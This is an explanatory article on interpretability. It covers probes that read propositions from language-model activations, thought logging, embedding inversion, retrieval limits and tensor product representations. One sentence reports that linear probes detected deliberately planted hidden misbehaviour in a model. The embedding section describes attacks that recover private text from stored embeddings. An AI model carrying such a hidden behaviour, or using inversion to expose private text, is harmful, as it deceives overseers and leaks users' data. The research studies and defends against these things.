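# What Neural Networks Represent and Believe: Reading Propositions from Embeddings and Activations

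## Propositions, beliefs and vectors

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text by doing arithmetic on lists of numbers, called vectors. Given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", it turns each word into a vector, then computes further vectors from those to predict the next word. A person who reads the same text takes away two claims, each of which could be false and could be restated in other words or another language. We can't see these claims by looking at the numbers, but the model can usually answer that Greg is the nurse, so the vectors must encode that information. In interpretability, the study of the inner workings of AI systems, a growing number of researchers are trying to recover such claims from the vectors and to settle when a recovered claim counts as a belief.

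The Greg and Laura example comes from *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2025), in which Feng, Russell and Steinhardt decoded the two facts from a model's internal vectors as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). They needed to recover the pairings because the same traces of "Greg", "nurse", "Laura" and "physicist" would appear if the two had swapped jobs. Even decoding the right pairing doesn't establish whether the model takes the claim to be true, or whether the information affects what the model goes on to write.

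### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is a content that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", two different sentences that express the same proposition. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the philosopher David Chalmers, starts from a standard view that propositions are made up of concepts. On this view, the proposition that Greg is a nurse contains the concepts of Greg and of a nurse.

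A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition. Greg's employer may believe that Greg is a nurse, his mother may want it to be true, and a novelist may suppose it to work out a plot. These are different attitudes to the same proposition, and we should expect different behaviour from each. Belief comes in degrees, and a credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with credence 0.25 in rain today thinks there is a one in four chance of rain.

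Philosophers also distinguish active beliefs from stored ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. He seldom thinks about this, but he still believes it while he is asleep or thinking about lunch. Chalmers proposes a rough correspondence for neural networks. Active attitudes would lie in the activations, the vectors a network computes afresh for each input, and stored ones in the weights, the numbers set in training and then kept fixed across inputs. Any large model would hold in its weights the fact that Paris is the capital of France. For a particular Greg who appears only in the input text, the fact that he is a nurse would be in the activations and would disappear with them once the text is gone.

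### Three things called an embedding

Researchers use the word "embedding" for several kinds of vector, and much confusion about what vectors can express comes from running them together.

The oldest kind is the fixed word vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs. These vectors are famous for a regularity that Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. The regularity is less consistent than this example suggests. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in the test that established its reputation but fewer than 30% in a larger, more varied test. A fixed vector for "nurse" is also identical in "Greg is a nurse" and "Greg is not a nurse", so it can represent only part of a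 proposition.

A sentence embedding is a single vector that represents a whole sentence. Search engines use these vectors to compare texts by meaning. A common way to make one is to average the vectors a model computes for each word. Since sentences express propositions, their embeddings seem like the natural place to look for propositions, though representing a whole sentence with one vector has drawbacks.

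Most of the research on belief concerns activations. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, computes one activation for each layer at each position in the text. Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, so it computes 320 activations for a text of ten words. Each activation has 4,096 numbers.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how a transformer builds an activation. It begins at each position with the fixed vector for the word there. Every layer then adds two contributions to that running total:

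h (after the layer) = h (before) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. Each position produces a "query", a "key" and a "value" vector, then receives a weighted sum of values, in which a value gets more weight the better its key matches the query. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then transforms each position separately, and researchers have linked it to the recall of facts stored in the weights. An activation is therefore the original word vector plus everything the layers have added so far. In models that generate text, a position can't receive information from later positions, which limits where Greg's job can be found. The activation at "nurse" can contain information about Greg, but the activation at "Greg", at the start of the text, can contain nothing about nursing because the model computed it without access to the later words.

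### Reading a vector with a linear probe

The standard instrument for reading an activation is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels. A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive score counts as "yes" and a negative one as "no". Training adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as well as possible.

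Suppose activations had only two numbers, and a probe for "this person is a nurse" had learned w = (2, −1) and b = −1. If the activation at the end of Greg's sentence is (2, 1), the score is 2×2 − 1×1 − 1 = 2, which means yes. If the activation at the end of Laura's sentence is (0.5, 1.5), the score is 1 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5, which means no. The logistic function turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.18. On graph paper, the probe is a straight line with the activations it classifies as "nurse" on one side, and w is perpendicular to that line.

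A probe can only find what its designer thought to label, and a small change in the labels can decide whether it succeeds. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The first probes did poorly even though the board could be read from the model's activations, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

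### Information and use

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, which is a modest finding on its own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) explains why mathematically. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the sentence's properties than the sentence does. If different sentences always yield different activations, they contain the same amount. A powerful enough probe can then decode any property the text determines, regardless of how the model has processed the text.

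The same paper concludes that researchers should always use the best probe they can build. Barez and colleagues instead recommend the simplest probe that will do, because their aim is different. A strong probe is right for measuring how much information is present, but wrong for learning whether the model has already put that information into a convenient form. A complex probe may do that work itself, and researchers may then wrongly credit the model. One safeguard is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. The gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones gives some idea of how much of the success comes from the activations rather than the probe.

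Even a simple probe with a large gap may have detected a by-product of earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test whether the model uses what the probe found, researchers change the activation and run the rest of the model on the result. One procedure deletes the part of h that lies along the probe's direction. In the two-number example, Greg's activation (2, 1) becomes (0.8, 1.6) and Laura's becomes (0.7, 1.4), and the probe now gives both a score of exactly −1. If the model can also no longer identify the nurse, it was relying on that direction. Another procedure gives Greg's activation the value that Laura's has along w, which turns (2, 1) into (0.6, 1.7). If the probe has found what the model uses, the model should stop treating Greg as a nurse.

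Both procedures can give misleading results. Barez and colleagues caution that a model may keep a second copy of the information elsewhere, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the model wasn't using the deleted copy. An edit can also push an activation to values that no real text would produce, and the model's response may then reveal little about how it normally works.

However, a probe can decode accurately and still fail when used to change a model's predictions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) demonstrates this in a small transformer trained on sequences from an artificial random process with three hidden states. Predicting these sequences optimally requires tracking the probability of each hidden state, which can be calculated exactly. An ordinary least-squares probe recovered these probabilities from the activations almost perfectly, with a mean squared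 error of about 0.0001, but shifting activations along the probe's directions barely changed the model's predictions. A second probe, which penalized large weights, had about forty times the decoding error, but steering with it reduced the error between the model's predictions and the correct ones from 0.214 to 0.002.

The explanation lies in the arithmetic of fitting. Take the directions along which activations vary independently of one another. The weight that least squares gives to each is

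weight = (covariance with the label) / (variance along the direction)

When activations hardly vary along a direction, the divisor is close to zero, so even a tiny correlation with the label produces an enormous weight. In the small transformer, a single direction with almost no variance accounted for more than 90% of the probe's squared weight. The penalty prevents this by adding a constant to the divisor. However, Emneby and colleagues used intervention results to choose the penalty's strength, so they were partly selecting for good steering. They found a similar pattern when probing Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, but there the unpenalised probe also did much worse on names that were not in its training data. An ordinary check for overfitting would have caught the problem in Llama-2-7B, but not in the small transformer.

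A probe can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Google's Gemma-2-9B and broke its direction down into features. Of the 16 features that weighed most in the probe, only 2 were also among the 16 to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting features important to both changed 13–27% of the model's answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Deleting features important only to the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed: deleting the shared features changed 12% of answers and deleting the probe-only features changed 8.5%. The probe-only features evidently affect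 the model's answers too, though less than the shared ones.

Some philosophers include use in the definition of representation. Harding's criterion, for example, is that a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses the information to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this ties every verdict to a particular task and so makes the verdicts less general. The objection is fair if the aim is a theory of representation, but the criterion is about right for deciding whether a probe has found information the model uses. If the aim is only to raise an alarm, it can be enough that the information is present. Barez and colleagues report that simple linear probes detected hidden, deliberately planted misbehaviour in a model almost perfectly, and they make no claim about how the model produced it.

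### From active concepts to a log of attitudes

Features that pass these tests may still represent only parts of propositions. Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts active in a system, from propositional interpretability, which identifies the system's attitudes to propositions, and argues that safety depends on the latter. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing an order to kill humans or a prohibition on killing them, and a list of active concepts would be the same in either case.

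Much of the best-known work in the field is conceptual in this sense. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. This shows that the model uses the direction, but not what it takes to be true of the bridge. A proposition also requires binding, the links that determine who is the nurse and who is the physicist, and Feng and colleagues looked for these links.

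Identifying a bound proposition in a system doesn't establish the system's attitude toward it. Chalmers gives the example of a system that represents some group of people as unsuccessful. The system might believe this, have it as a goal, or be supposing it for the sake of argument, and the difference matters to anyone worried about biased decisions. Researchers have made the most progress in probing for belief-like states, because they can label the training examples by checking what is true, whereas they have no comparable way to label examples for a model's goals.

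The long-term aim that Chalmers sets for the field is "thought logging": a second system that takes in the full computational state of an AI system, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and writes out its attitudes as they come and go. His own sample follows a chess program from the goal of winning, by way of a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, to the move itself. For a model that has just processed the text about Greg and Laura, and whose user wants to know which of them could dress a wound, an invented log in the same style might run:

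| Attitude | Proposition | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Greg is a nurse | 0.97 |
| Judgement | Laura is a physicist | 0.97 |
| Goal | The user learns who can dress a wound | |
| Judgement | Greg can dress a wound | 0.90 |
| Action | The model answers "Greg" | |

Chalmers would also like the log to record reasons. The fourth line would then list as its reasons the first line and a belief stored in the weights that nurses know how to dress wounds. A further extension would name the mechanism behind each line.

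A complete log of attitudes is impossible, because anyone who believes that Greg is a nurse arguably also believes, in the stored sense, that Greg is a nurse or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only the active attitudes, or letting users query the log for those that matter to them. Current probes fall well short even of this, because each one needs its proposition, or at least the parts of it, specified in advance, and a useful log would have to contain entries that nobody anticipated. Chalmers judged in 2025 that no broad and reliable technique existed.

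There may also be no single correct log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, revives an argument that the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson made about interpreting people. If an agent's beliefs are those assigned by the interpretation that makes best sense of it, several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit equally well, and a log would partly reflect the choices of whoever designed the logger. Access to the activations does not remove the problem, because the argument already counts an agent's internal organisation as evidence. The abstract concludes that one must either give up that account of belief or find stricter constraints on what counts as a good interpretation.

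## What a sentence embedding keeps and what it loses

Averaging word vectors to make a sentence embedding is one kind of pooling, which combines several vectors into one, entry by entry. From (1, 0) and (3, 2), average pooling gives (2, 1), sum pooling gives (4, 2), and max pooling, which keeps the larger number in each position, gives (3, 2). Developers often pool again to combine paragraph embeddings into a document embedding.

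Averaging fixed word vectors discards word order, so "Greg trains Laura" and "Laura trains Greg" get the same embedding. Averaging activations instead reduces the problem, because each activation contains information about the surrounding words. Some encodings avoid it by giving each role its own part of the vector.

For search, developers also train the model on pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training moves the two vectors of a pair closer together and pushes the vectors of unrelated texts apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

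cos(u, v) = u·v / (length of u × length of v)

It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

We can test in three ways whether such a vector captures the meaning of a sentence. The first is to try to recover the wording from the vector alone, which is often possible for short texts. The second is to judge whether one sentence follows from another by how close their vectors are, but closeness is a poor guide to this. The third is to use a simple classifier to read off the vector which logical formulas hold, given what the text says, and this works only under tight restrictions.

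### Recovering the wording

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that embeddings of short texts can be turned back into words. Companies often store embeddings of private text on the assumption that this is impossible. In the paper's method, Vec2Text, one model guesses the text from its embedding. The guess is then embedded, and a second model revises it using the difference between its embedding and the original. The embedding and revision steps then repeat.

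On texts of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the program's first guess was never exactly right. After fifty rounds of correction, it recovered 41% of the texts exactly, or 92% when it pursued several candidate revisions at once. For an OpenAI embedding model, exact recovery fell from 61% on 32-token texts to 8% on texts of about 81 tokens, though the longer reconstructions still shared most of their words with the originals.

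The latest figures come from *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026), which adapted Vec2Text to newer commercial models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Elaasar and Lopes recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. The rate was 24.5% for general instructions, 14.4% for Wikipedia passages and 9.8% for snippets of code. They used only five rounds of correction and followed one candidate at a time, so an attack with more rounds and more candidates would probably recover more. But a decoder might complete "What are the symptoms of..." partly by guessing, and they ran no comparison without the embedding to measure how often this happens.

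Attackers also need less preparation than they used to. Vec2Text trains on millions of texts paired with their embeddings. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text, that works without leaked pairs if the attacker can send texts to the embedding model and see the vectors it returns.

A vector can hold far more text than these attacks recover. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that a language model can reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector. But each vector has to be found by a search tailored to one text, whereas an ordinary embedding model computes its vector in a single pass.

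### Closeness and what follows

The details needed to recover the exact text, which can include a "not", seem to have little effect on which vectors are close to each other. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to embeddings, the reconstruction score fell to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by only 2%.

Embeddings made by averaging fixed word vectors show why. If the vectors for different words are perpendicular and equally long, "Greg is a nurse" and "Greg is not a nurse", which share four words, have a cosine similarity of 4/(√4 × √5), or about 0.89. "Greg works in healthcare", which follows from the first sentence, shares only "Greg" with it and scores 0.25. The similarity between a sentence and its negation rises with length, reaching 0.95 for a sentence of ten words. Real word vectors aren't perpendicular, and the similarity between "nurse" and "healthcare"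 would raise the 0.25. Training on related pairs also changes the numbers, but it doesn't necessarily separate a sentence from its negation, since the two are about the same thing.

Cosine similarity cannot show whether one sentence implies another, because it is the same in both directions and implication often isn't. For example, "Greg is a nurse" implies "Somebody is a nurse", but not the other way round.

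Search provides a practical test, because a good result is often a document from which the answer follows. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) introduces a very simple test called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that one person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a certain thing, such as apples. Exactly two documents are right for each query. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the right documents when they could return 100 per query. In a version with only 46 documents, the best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the right documents when it returned two per query. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the 46 documents as text, answered all 1,000 queries correctly.

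Keyword search also scored nearly perfectly on LIMIT. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, keyword search's score fell by 89%, while the score of one of the embedding models fell by 39%. So embeddings keep some information about meaning that keyword search misses, even though they lose particular facts.

Weller and colleagues trace the problem to geometry. Suppose there are n documents, and that for every possible set of k documents some query vector must score all of them higher than the rest by at least 2γ. All vectors have length 1. The query vectors for two different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ drawn around them don't overlap. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes in d dimensions limits how many there can be, which gives

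d ≥ ln(number of possible sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, this requires at least 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions. The requirement is high when queries have many right answers, but it grows slowly with the size of the collection. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) similarly proves that the dimension needed by the best possible embeddings grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

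The bound holds, but it can't explain the failures on LIMIT. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the 46-document version, 12 dimensions were enough, yet models with thousands of dimensions failed. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) examined this gap on 20 datasets by keeping the document vectors fixed and using the known answers to search for the best vector for each query. Searching with these vectors found more than 95% of the right documents on nearly every dataset. Models that produced the query vector from the query's text rarely found more than 50%.

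The 95% figure shows that there is room for the right query vector, but it is weak evidence that the document vectors represent who likes what. With 768 numbers per vector, even random document vectors would almost always pass when a query has two right answers, because the sum of those two documents' vectors is much closer to both of them than to any of the others.

The models seem unable to learn a general rule for turning a question into the right vector. After extra training on LIMIT, one embedding model answered every training query perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new queries, even though all of those documents were in its training data. A model that keeps a separate vector for each token, and so can match "apples" in the query with "apples" in the document, found 99.8%. Wikum and colleagues also construct an artificial task that a small network could perform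 perfectly, but that a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to learn. They do not show that ordinary search resembles this task.

### Embeddings as states of knowledge

Instead of asking what a vector is close to, one can ask what it records as known. Schockaert (2022), in *Embeddings as Epistemic States*, takes this approach and asks when pooling vectors amounts to pooling knowledge. Write Γ(e) for the set of properties that a vector e records as known, and ⋄ for a pooling operator. The epistemic pooling principle is

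Γ(e ⋄ f) = Γ(e) ∪ Γ(f)

In words, the pooled vector should record everything that either source recorded, and nothing else.

Suppose four reports are each scored for evidence that Greg is a nurse, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as knowing it. One report scores 1, and the other three score 0 because they don't mention Greg's job. Pooling the scores by averaging gives 0.25, which loses the fact even though no report contradicted it. Taking the maximum gives 1, which keeps it. Summing also gives 1 here, but four reports that each score 0.2 would sum to 0.8, which counts as knowing that Greg is a nurse even though no single report reached 0.5.

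Averaging and summing can satisfy the principle if no entry is ever negative and anything above zero counts as known, but then the slightest noise also counts as knowledge. Some restriction on the vectors is unavoidable. For averaging, this is because any vector f is the average of any other vector e and 2f − e. If e records that Greg is a nurse, the principle requires f to record it too. Without a restriction, every vector would therefore record the same things.

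Schockaert's results also cover the Hadamard product, which multiplies vectors entry by entry:

| Pooling operator | Restriction needed to satisfy the principle | Can a linear classifier check formulas? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Only some vectors allowed, such as those with no negative entries | No |
| Sum | Only some vectors allowed, such as those with no negative entries | No |
| Maximum | None on the entries | Only if entries have an upper limit |
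| Hadamard product | None on the entries | Only if no entry is negative |

All four operators need at least as many dimensions as there are properties. LIMIT has 1,850 things a person might like, so vectors would need at least 1,850 numbers to meet the principle for all of them.

Logical formulas need much larger vectors. Schockaert represents them using possible worlds, each of which assigns true or false to every basic statement. "Greg is a nurse" and "Laura is a physicist" give four worlds. Each property now means that a particular world is known not to be the real one, and a formula holds when the vector rules out every world in which it is false. The number of worlds doubles with each new statement, so a vector of 4,096 numbers would be enough for only 12 independent statements. Schockaert concludes that a network has to divide its knowledge among several vectors, such as one for each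 person or relationship, to reason about more than toy problems.

A linear classifier cannot correctly detect every conjunction, because the score it gives the average of two vectors is the average of their scores. Suppose one source establishes only that Greg is a nurse and another only that Laura is a physicist. Neither establishes "Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist", so a correct classifier must give both sources' vectors a score of zero or less. Their average then also scores zero or less. But by the pooling principle, the average contains both facts, so its score should be positive.

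Summing leads to the same contradiction. Adding Greg's vector to itself does not establish the combined claim, and neither does adding Laura's to itself. But the midpoint of these two results is the sum of Greg's and Laura's vectors, which does establish it.

Max pooling avoids this if no entry can exceed 0 and an entry of 0 means "known". With one entry for each of the two facts, Greg's source gives (0, −1) and Laura's gives (−1, 0). A linear classifier that adds the entries and requires a total of at least 0 rejects both, since each totals −1. The entrywise maximum of the two vectors is (0, 0), which the classifier accepts.

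Averaging can still work with a more complex classifier that checks each entry separately. A linear classifier is also enough if every entry is close to 0 or 1, since it can then check k entries by testing whether their total exceeds k − 1. But averaging tends to produce values in between, like the 0.25 in the example above. Schockaert suggests this helps explain why graph neural networks, which usually average or sum messages from neighbouring points, often do poorly at reasoning.

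These results apply to vectors that satisfy the principle exactly and for every input. A model could break it in rare cases and still be useful. The limits also come from the pooling operators rather than from how much a vector can hold. Schockaert points out that, with a complicated enough way of combining them, single numbers could replace the vectors by using one digit for each property.

### Learning "and", "or" and "not"

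A vector large enough to encode logical formulas would still be of little use if the model didn't distinguish "and" from "or". Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick tested whether models can learn the difference from text alone in *AND does not mean OR* (2021). They trained small language models on 100,000 formulas of propositional logic, with five interchangeable symbols for each of "and", "or" and "not". If a model had learned the meanings, its vectors for the five "and" symbols should be closer to one another than to its vectors for the "or" symbols.

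Nearly all the models separated "not" from "and" and "or", probably because "not" applies to one formula while the others join two. They mostly failed to separate "and" from "or". These two can fill exactly the same positions, so a model can tell them apart only by how they affect a formula's truth. For instance, a text without contradictions may contain "A or not A" but never "A and not A". Removing contradictions from the training text helped the transformers somewhat, but only one model separated "and" from "or" perfectly, and its training text stated after each formula which basic statements were true.

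The models' generated text also supports this conclusion. About 0.7% of the larger transformer's output consisted of grammatical contradictions, whether or not its training text contained any.

This is weak evidence about current language models. The largest model in the experiment had 545,000 parameters. Traylor and colleagues also examined only the fixed vectors for the symbols, so the difference between "and" and "or" may have emerged in later layers. A network may also reason correctly without encoding its knowledge in any single vector. As Schockaert notes, it could do logic by manipulating symbols, in which case we would have to look for its conclusions in the whole computation rather than in one pooled vector.

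## How one vector can encode who did what to whom

Adding up fixed word vectors loses word order, just as averaging them does. If the vector for "cats" is (2, 1) and the vector for "dogs" is (0, 3), they add up to (2, 4) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", and adding a vector for "chase" changes both totals equally. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the difficulty of representing which item is in which position.

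One solution is to use a separate vector for every combination of word and position, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. This distinguishes the two sentences, but with 10,000 words and 50 positions, a network would have to learn 500,000 vectors. The vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object would also be unrelated, so what the network learned about cats in one position wouldn't help it in the other.

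### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that traditional neural networks were not viable models of the mind. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their argument. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", a property known as systematicity. Symbolic systems, such as logics and programming languages, are systematic by design because they build both sentences from the same symbols by the same rules, but a neural network might learn one sentence without the other. Critics replied that some specialized networks were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, and that people were less systematic than they claimed.

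Fodor and Pylyshyn also believed that the structure of a thought must cause what the system does next. In a symbolic system, they wrote, "change the symbols and the system behaves quite differently". They accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, but didn't explain how to tell whether one had. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turned some of Fodor's later criteria into tests for image-recognition networks. The networks passed the tests for reusing a concept across images and for deleting one concept without damaging the others. But they failed the causal test, in which deleting a concept should have changed their answers in a particular way. Lovering and Pavlick caution that better deletion methods might give different results. The tests also didn't address binding, because the concepts were simple combinations, such as a ring of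 ovals, in which order doesn't matter.

### The tensor product representation

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, proposed a solution to the binding problem in 1990. His tensor product representation treats a sentence as a set of fillers, such as "cats" and "dogs", each paired with a role, such as subject or object. Each filler and each role has its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, we multiply every entry of f by every entry of r, which gives a grid of numbers written f ⊗ r. The sum of these grids represents the sentence.

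Take the word vectors above, with subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Writing each grid one row at a time,

cats ⊗ subject = [[2, 0], [1, 0]]

dogs ⊗ object = [[0, 0], [0, 3]]

sum = [[2, 0], [1, 3]]

To find the subject, we multiply the sum by the subject vector, an operation called unbinding. The first row gives 2×1 + 0×0 = 2 and the second gives 1×1 + 3×0 = 1, so we get (2, 1), the vector for "cats". Multiplying by the object vector instead gives (0, 3), or "dogs". If the animals swap places, the sum becomes [[0, 2], [3, 1]], and the subject is now (0, 3), or "dogs". The example omits "chase", which would need a third role and therefore role vectors with at least three entries.

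Unbinding is exact even if the role vectors aren't perpendicular, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If the object vector were (1, 1), for instance, the sum would be [[2, 0], [4, 3]]. Multiplying it by (1, −1) would return the subject, and by (0, 1) the object.

A network's activations are lists rather than grids, and they have no obvious layout. The general formula allows for this:

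h = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

Here Σ means adding up all the filler-role pairs, W is a table of weights that turns the grid into a vector of the right length, and b is a fixed vector. Suppose the grid for "cats chase dogs" is (2, 0, 1, 3), W replaces each pair of neighbours with their sum and difference, and b = (1, 1, 1, 1). The result is (3, 3, 5, −1). For "dogs chase cats" it is (3, −1, 5, 3). The vector for "cats" isn't visible in either list, but a network can recover it with simple arithmetic. The first and third entries are the same in both lists because they are just the order-blind total (2, 4) with 1 added to each number. The second and fourth entries depend on who is chasing whom.

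Smolensky thought that the learning methods of 1990 were too weak for networks to learn to represent language. He expected that if networks ever did, researchers would need this kind of analysis to explain how.

### Fitting the formula to trained networks

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks develop such codes without being designed to in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). In their method, DISCOVER, a researcher first lists the fillers and roles in each input. Training then finds the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's vectors. Finally, the researcher replaces the network's vectors for new inputs with the formula's and runs the rest of the network. If the answers stay correct, the formula has captured the information that the later stages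 use.

The first tests used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Across four network designs and the three tasks, the formula worked well when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list. Average accuracy was 97.3% in the worst of the twelve combinations and above 99% in the rest. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to adding up the letter vectors, worked poorly on these tasks but fairly well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. The networks seem to encode order mainly when the task requires it.

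The next experiment covered seven language models: GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14b, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma-3-27b. McCoy and colleagues examined the activation at the period that ends a sentence, because it is the first position where a model can access the complete sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this activation, then gave the decoder the formula's version of the activation instead. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder reconstructed every sentence exactly from either version. For lists of three to five nouns, it usually reconstructed over 85% exactly from the real activations and did about as well with the formula's versions.

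On more complicated sentences, the decoder was more accurate with the formula's vectors than with the activations it was trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real activations follow the formula only roughly and that the formula removes the noise. But the formula also starts from the correct words and positions, so it can restore details that the activations have partly lost.

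The decoder was new, so this experiment couldn't show that the language models themselves use the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore had GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, perform six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language:

| Domain | Task | GPT-OSS's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3 | Above 96% |
| Logic | Choose the conclusion that follows from two premises | 76% |
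| Code | Predict what a short Python program returns | Above 96% |
| Language | Turn an active sentence into a passive one | 94% |
| Language | Change a sentence from past to present tense | Above 96% |
| Language | Turn a statement into a yes/no question | Above 96% |

They replaced every layer's activations at each position where activations varied between problems, then let GPT-OSS answer. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the four domains, and the largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. In logic, the formula therefore preserved a mediocre performance, including its errors, so the result does not mean that GPT-OSS reasons reliably.

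The best fit came from assuming that each activation encodes its own word and all the words before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the activation at "helped" would contain "The", "spy" and "helped", each bound to a role that combines the word's grammatical position with that of "helped". Assuming that each activation encodes only its own word gave worse results.

### Moving an adjective inside the vectors

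Because the formula is a sum, a researcher can change one part of a sentence by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the edit is

new h = h − W(clever ⊗ subject adjective) + W(clever ⊗ object adjective)

GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In the tense-changing task, edits that moved an adjective from one noun to the other worked 98% of the time. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, with an average success rate of 90.3%. One edit replaced the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8, and the model's answer changed from −14 to −34.

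Editing only the activation at the word itself still worked almost as well for replacing one word with another, but often failed to move a word to a new position. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly at that word and spreads information about structure over later positions.

An edit that moves a word could work by changing its place in the word order rather than its grammatical position. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" with "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". Moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts it from fifth to eighth word in both sentences, but the grammatical change differs. In the tense-changing task, the edit made for one sentence never worked on the other. In sentences with relative clauses, such as "who advises the ambassador", mismatched edits worked up to 61% of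 the time, while matched ones worked at least 98% of the time. The edits evidently depend on grammar as well as word order.

These edits nearly satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn's causal requirement, because changing one constituent usually changes the behaviour in the expected way. However, the 90.3% average is still well below what a true symbolic system would achieve.

### Words in roles that the formula has not seen

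Even an accurate fit doesn't show that a network builds its codes from reusable words and roles. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with a model in which they gave each pair of letter and position an unrelated random vector. DISCOVER fitted this model well too, because W can store a separate vector for each pair.

The remedy was to withhold some word-role pairs when fitting the formula. The training examples might include "scientist" as an object, for instance, but never as a subject. If the network combines words with roles in a consistent way, the formula should be able to predict the missing vector. If it doesn't, the formula can do no better than assign the leftover words to the empty positions at random. For n unseen pairs, the chance of getting them all right is then 1 in n!, or one half for two pairs.

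As expected, the formula failed completely on the model with random vectors. It did well above chance on nearly all the other networks. On the six GPT-OSS tasks, its accuracy on problems with two unseen pairs was about 100% in code and the three language tasks, 94% in logic, and 43% in arithmetic. These figures come from the examples used to tune the method, but the separate test examples showed the same pattern. Except in arithmetic, these results are the best evidence that GPT-OSS has more than a list of memorized combinations.

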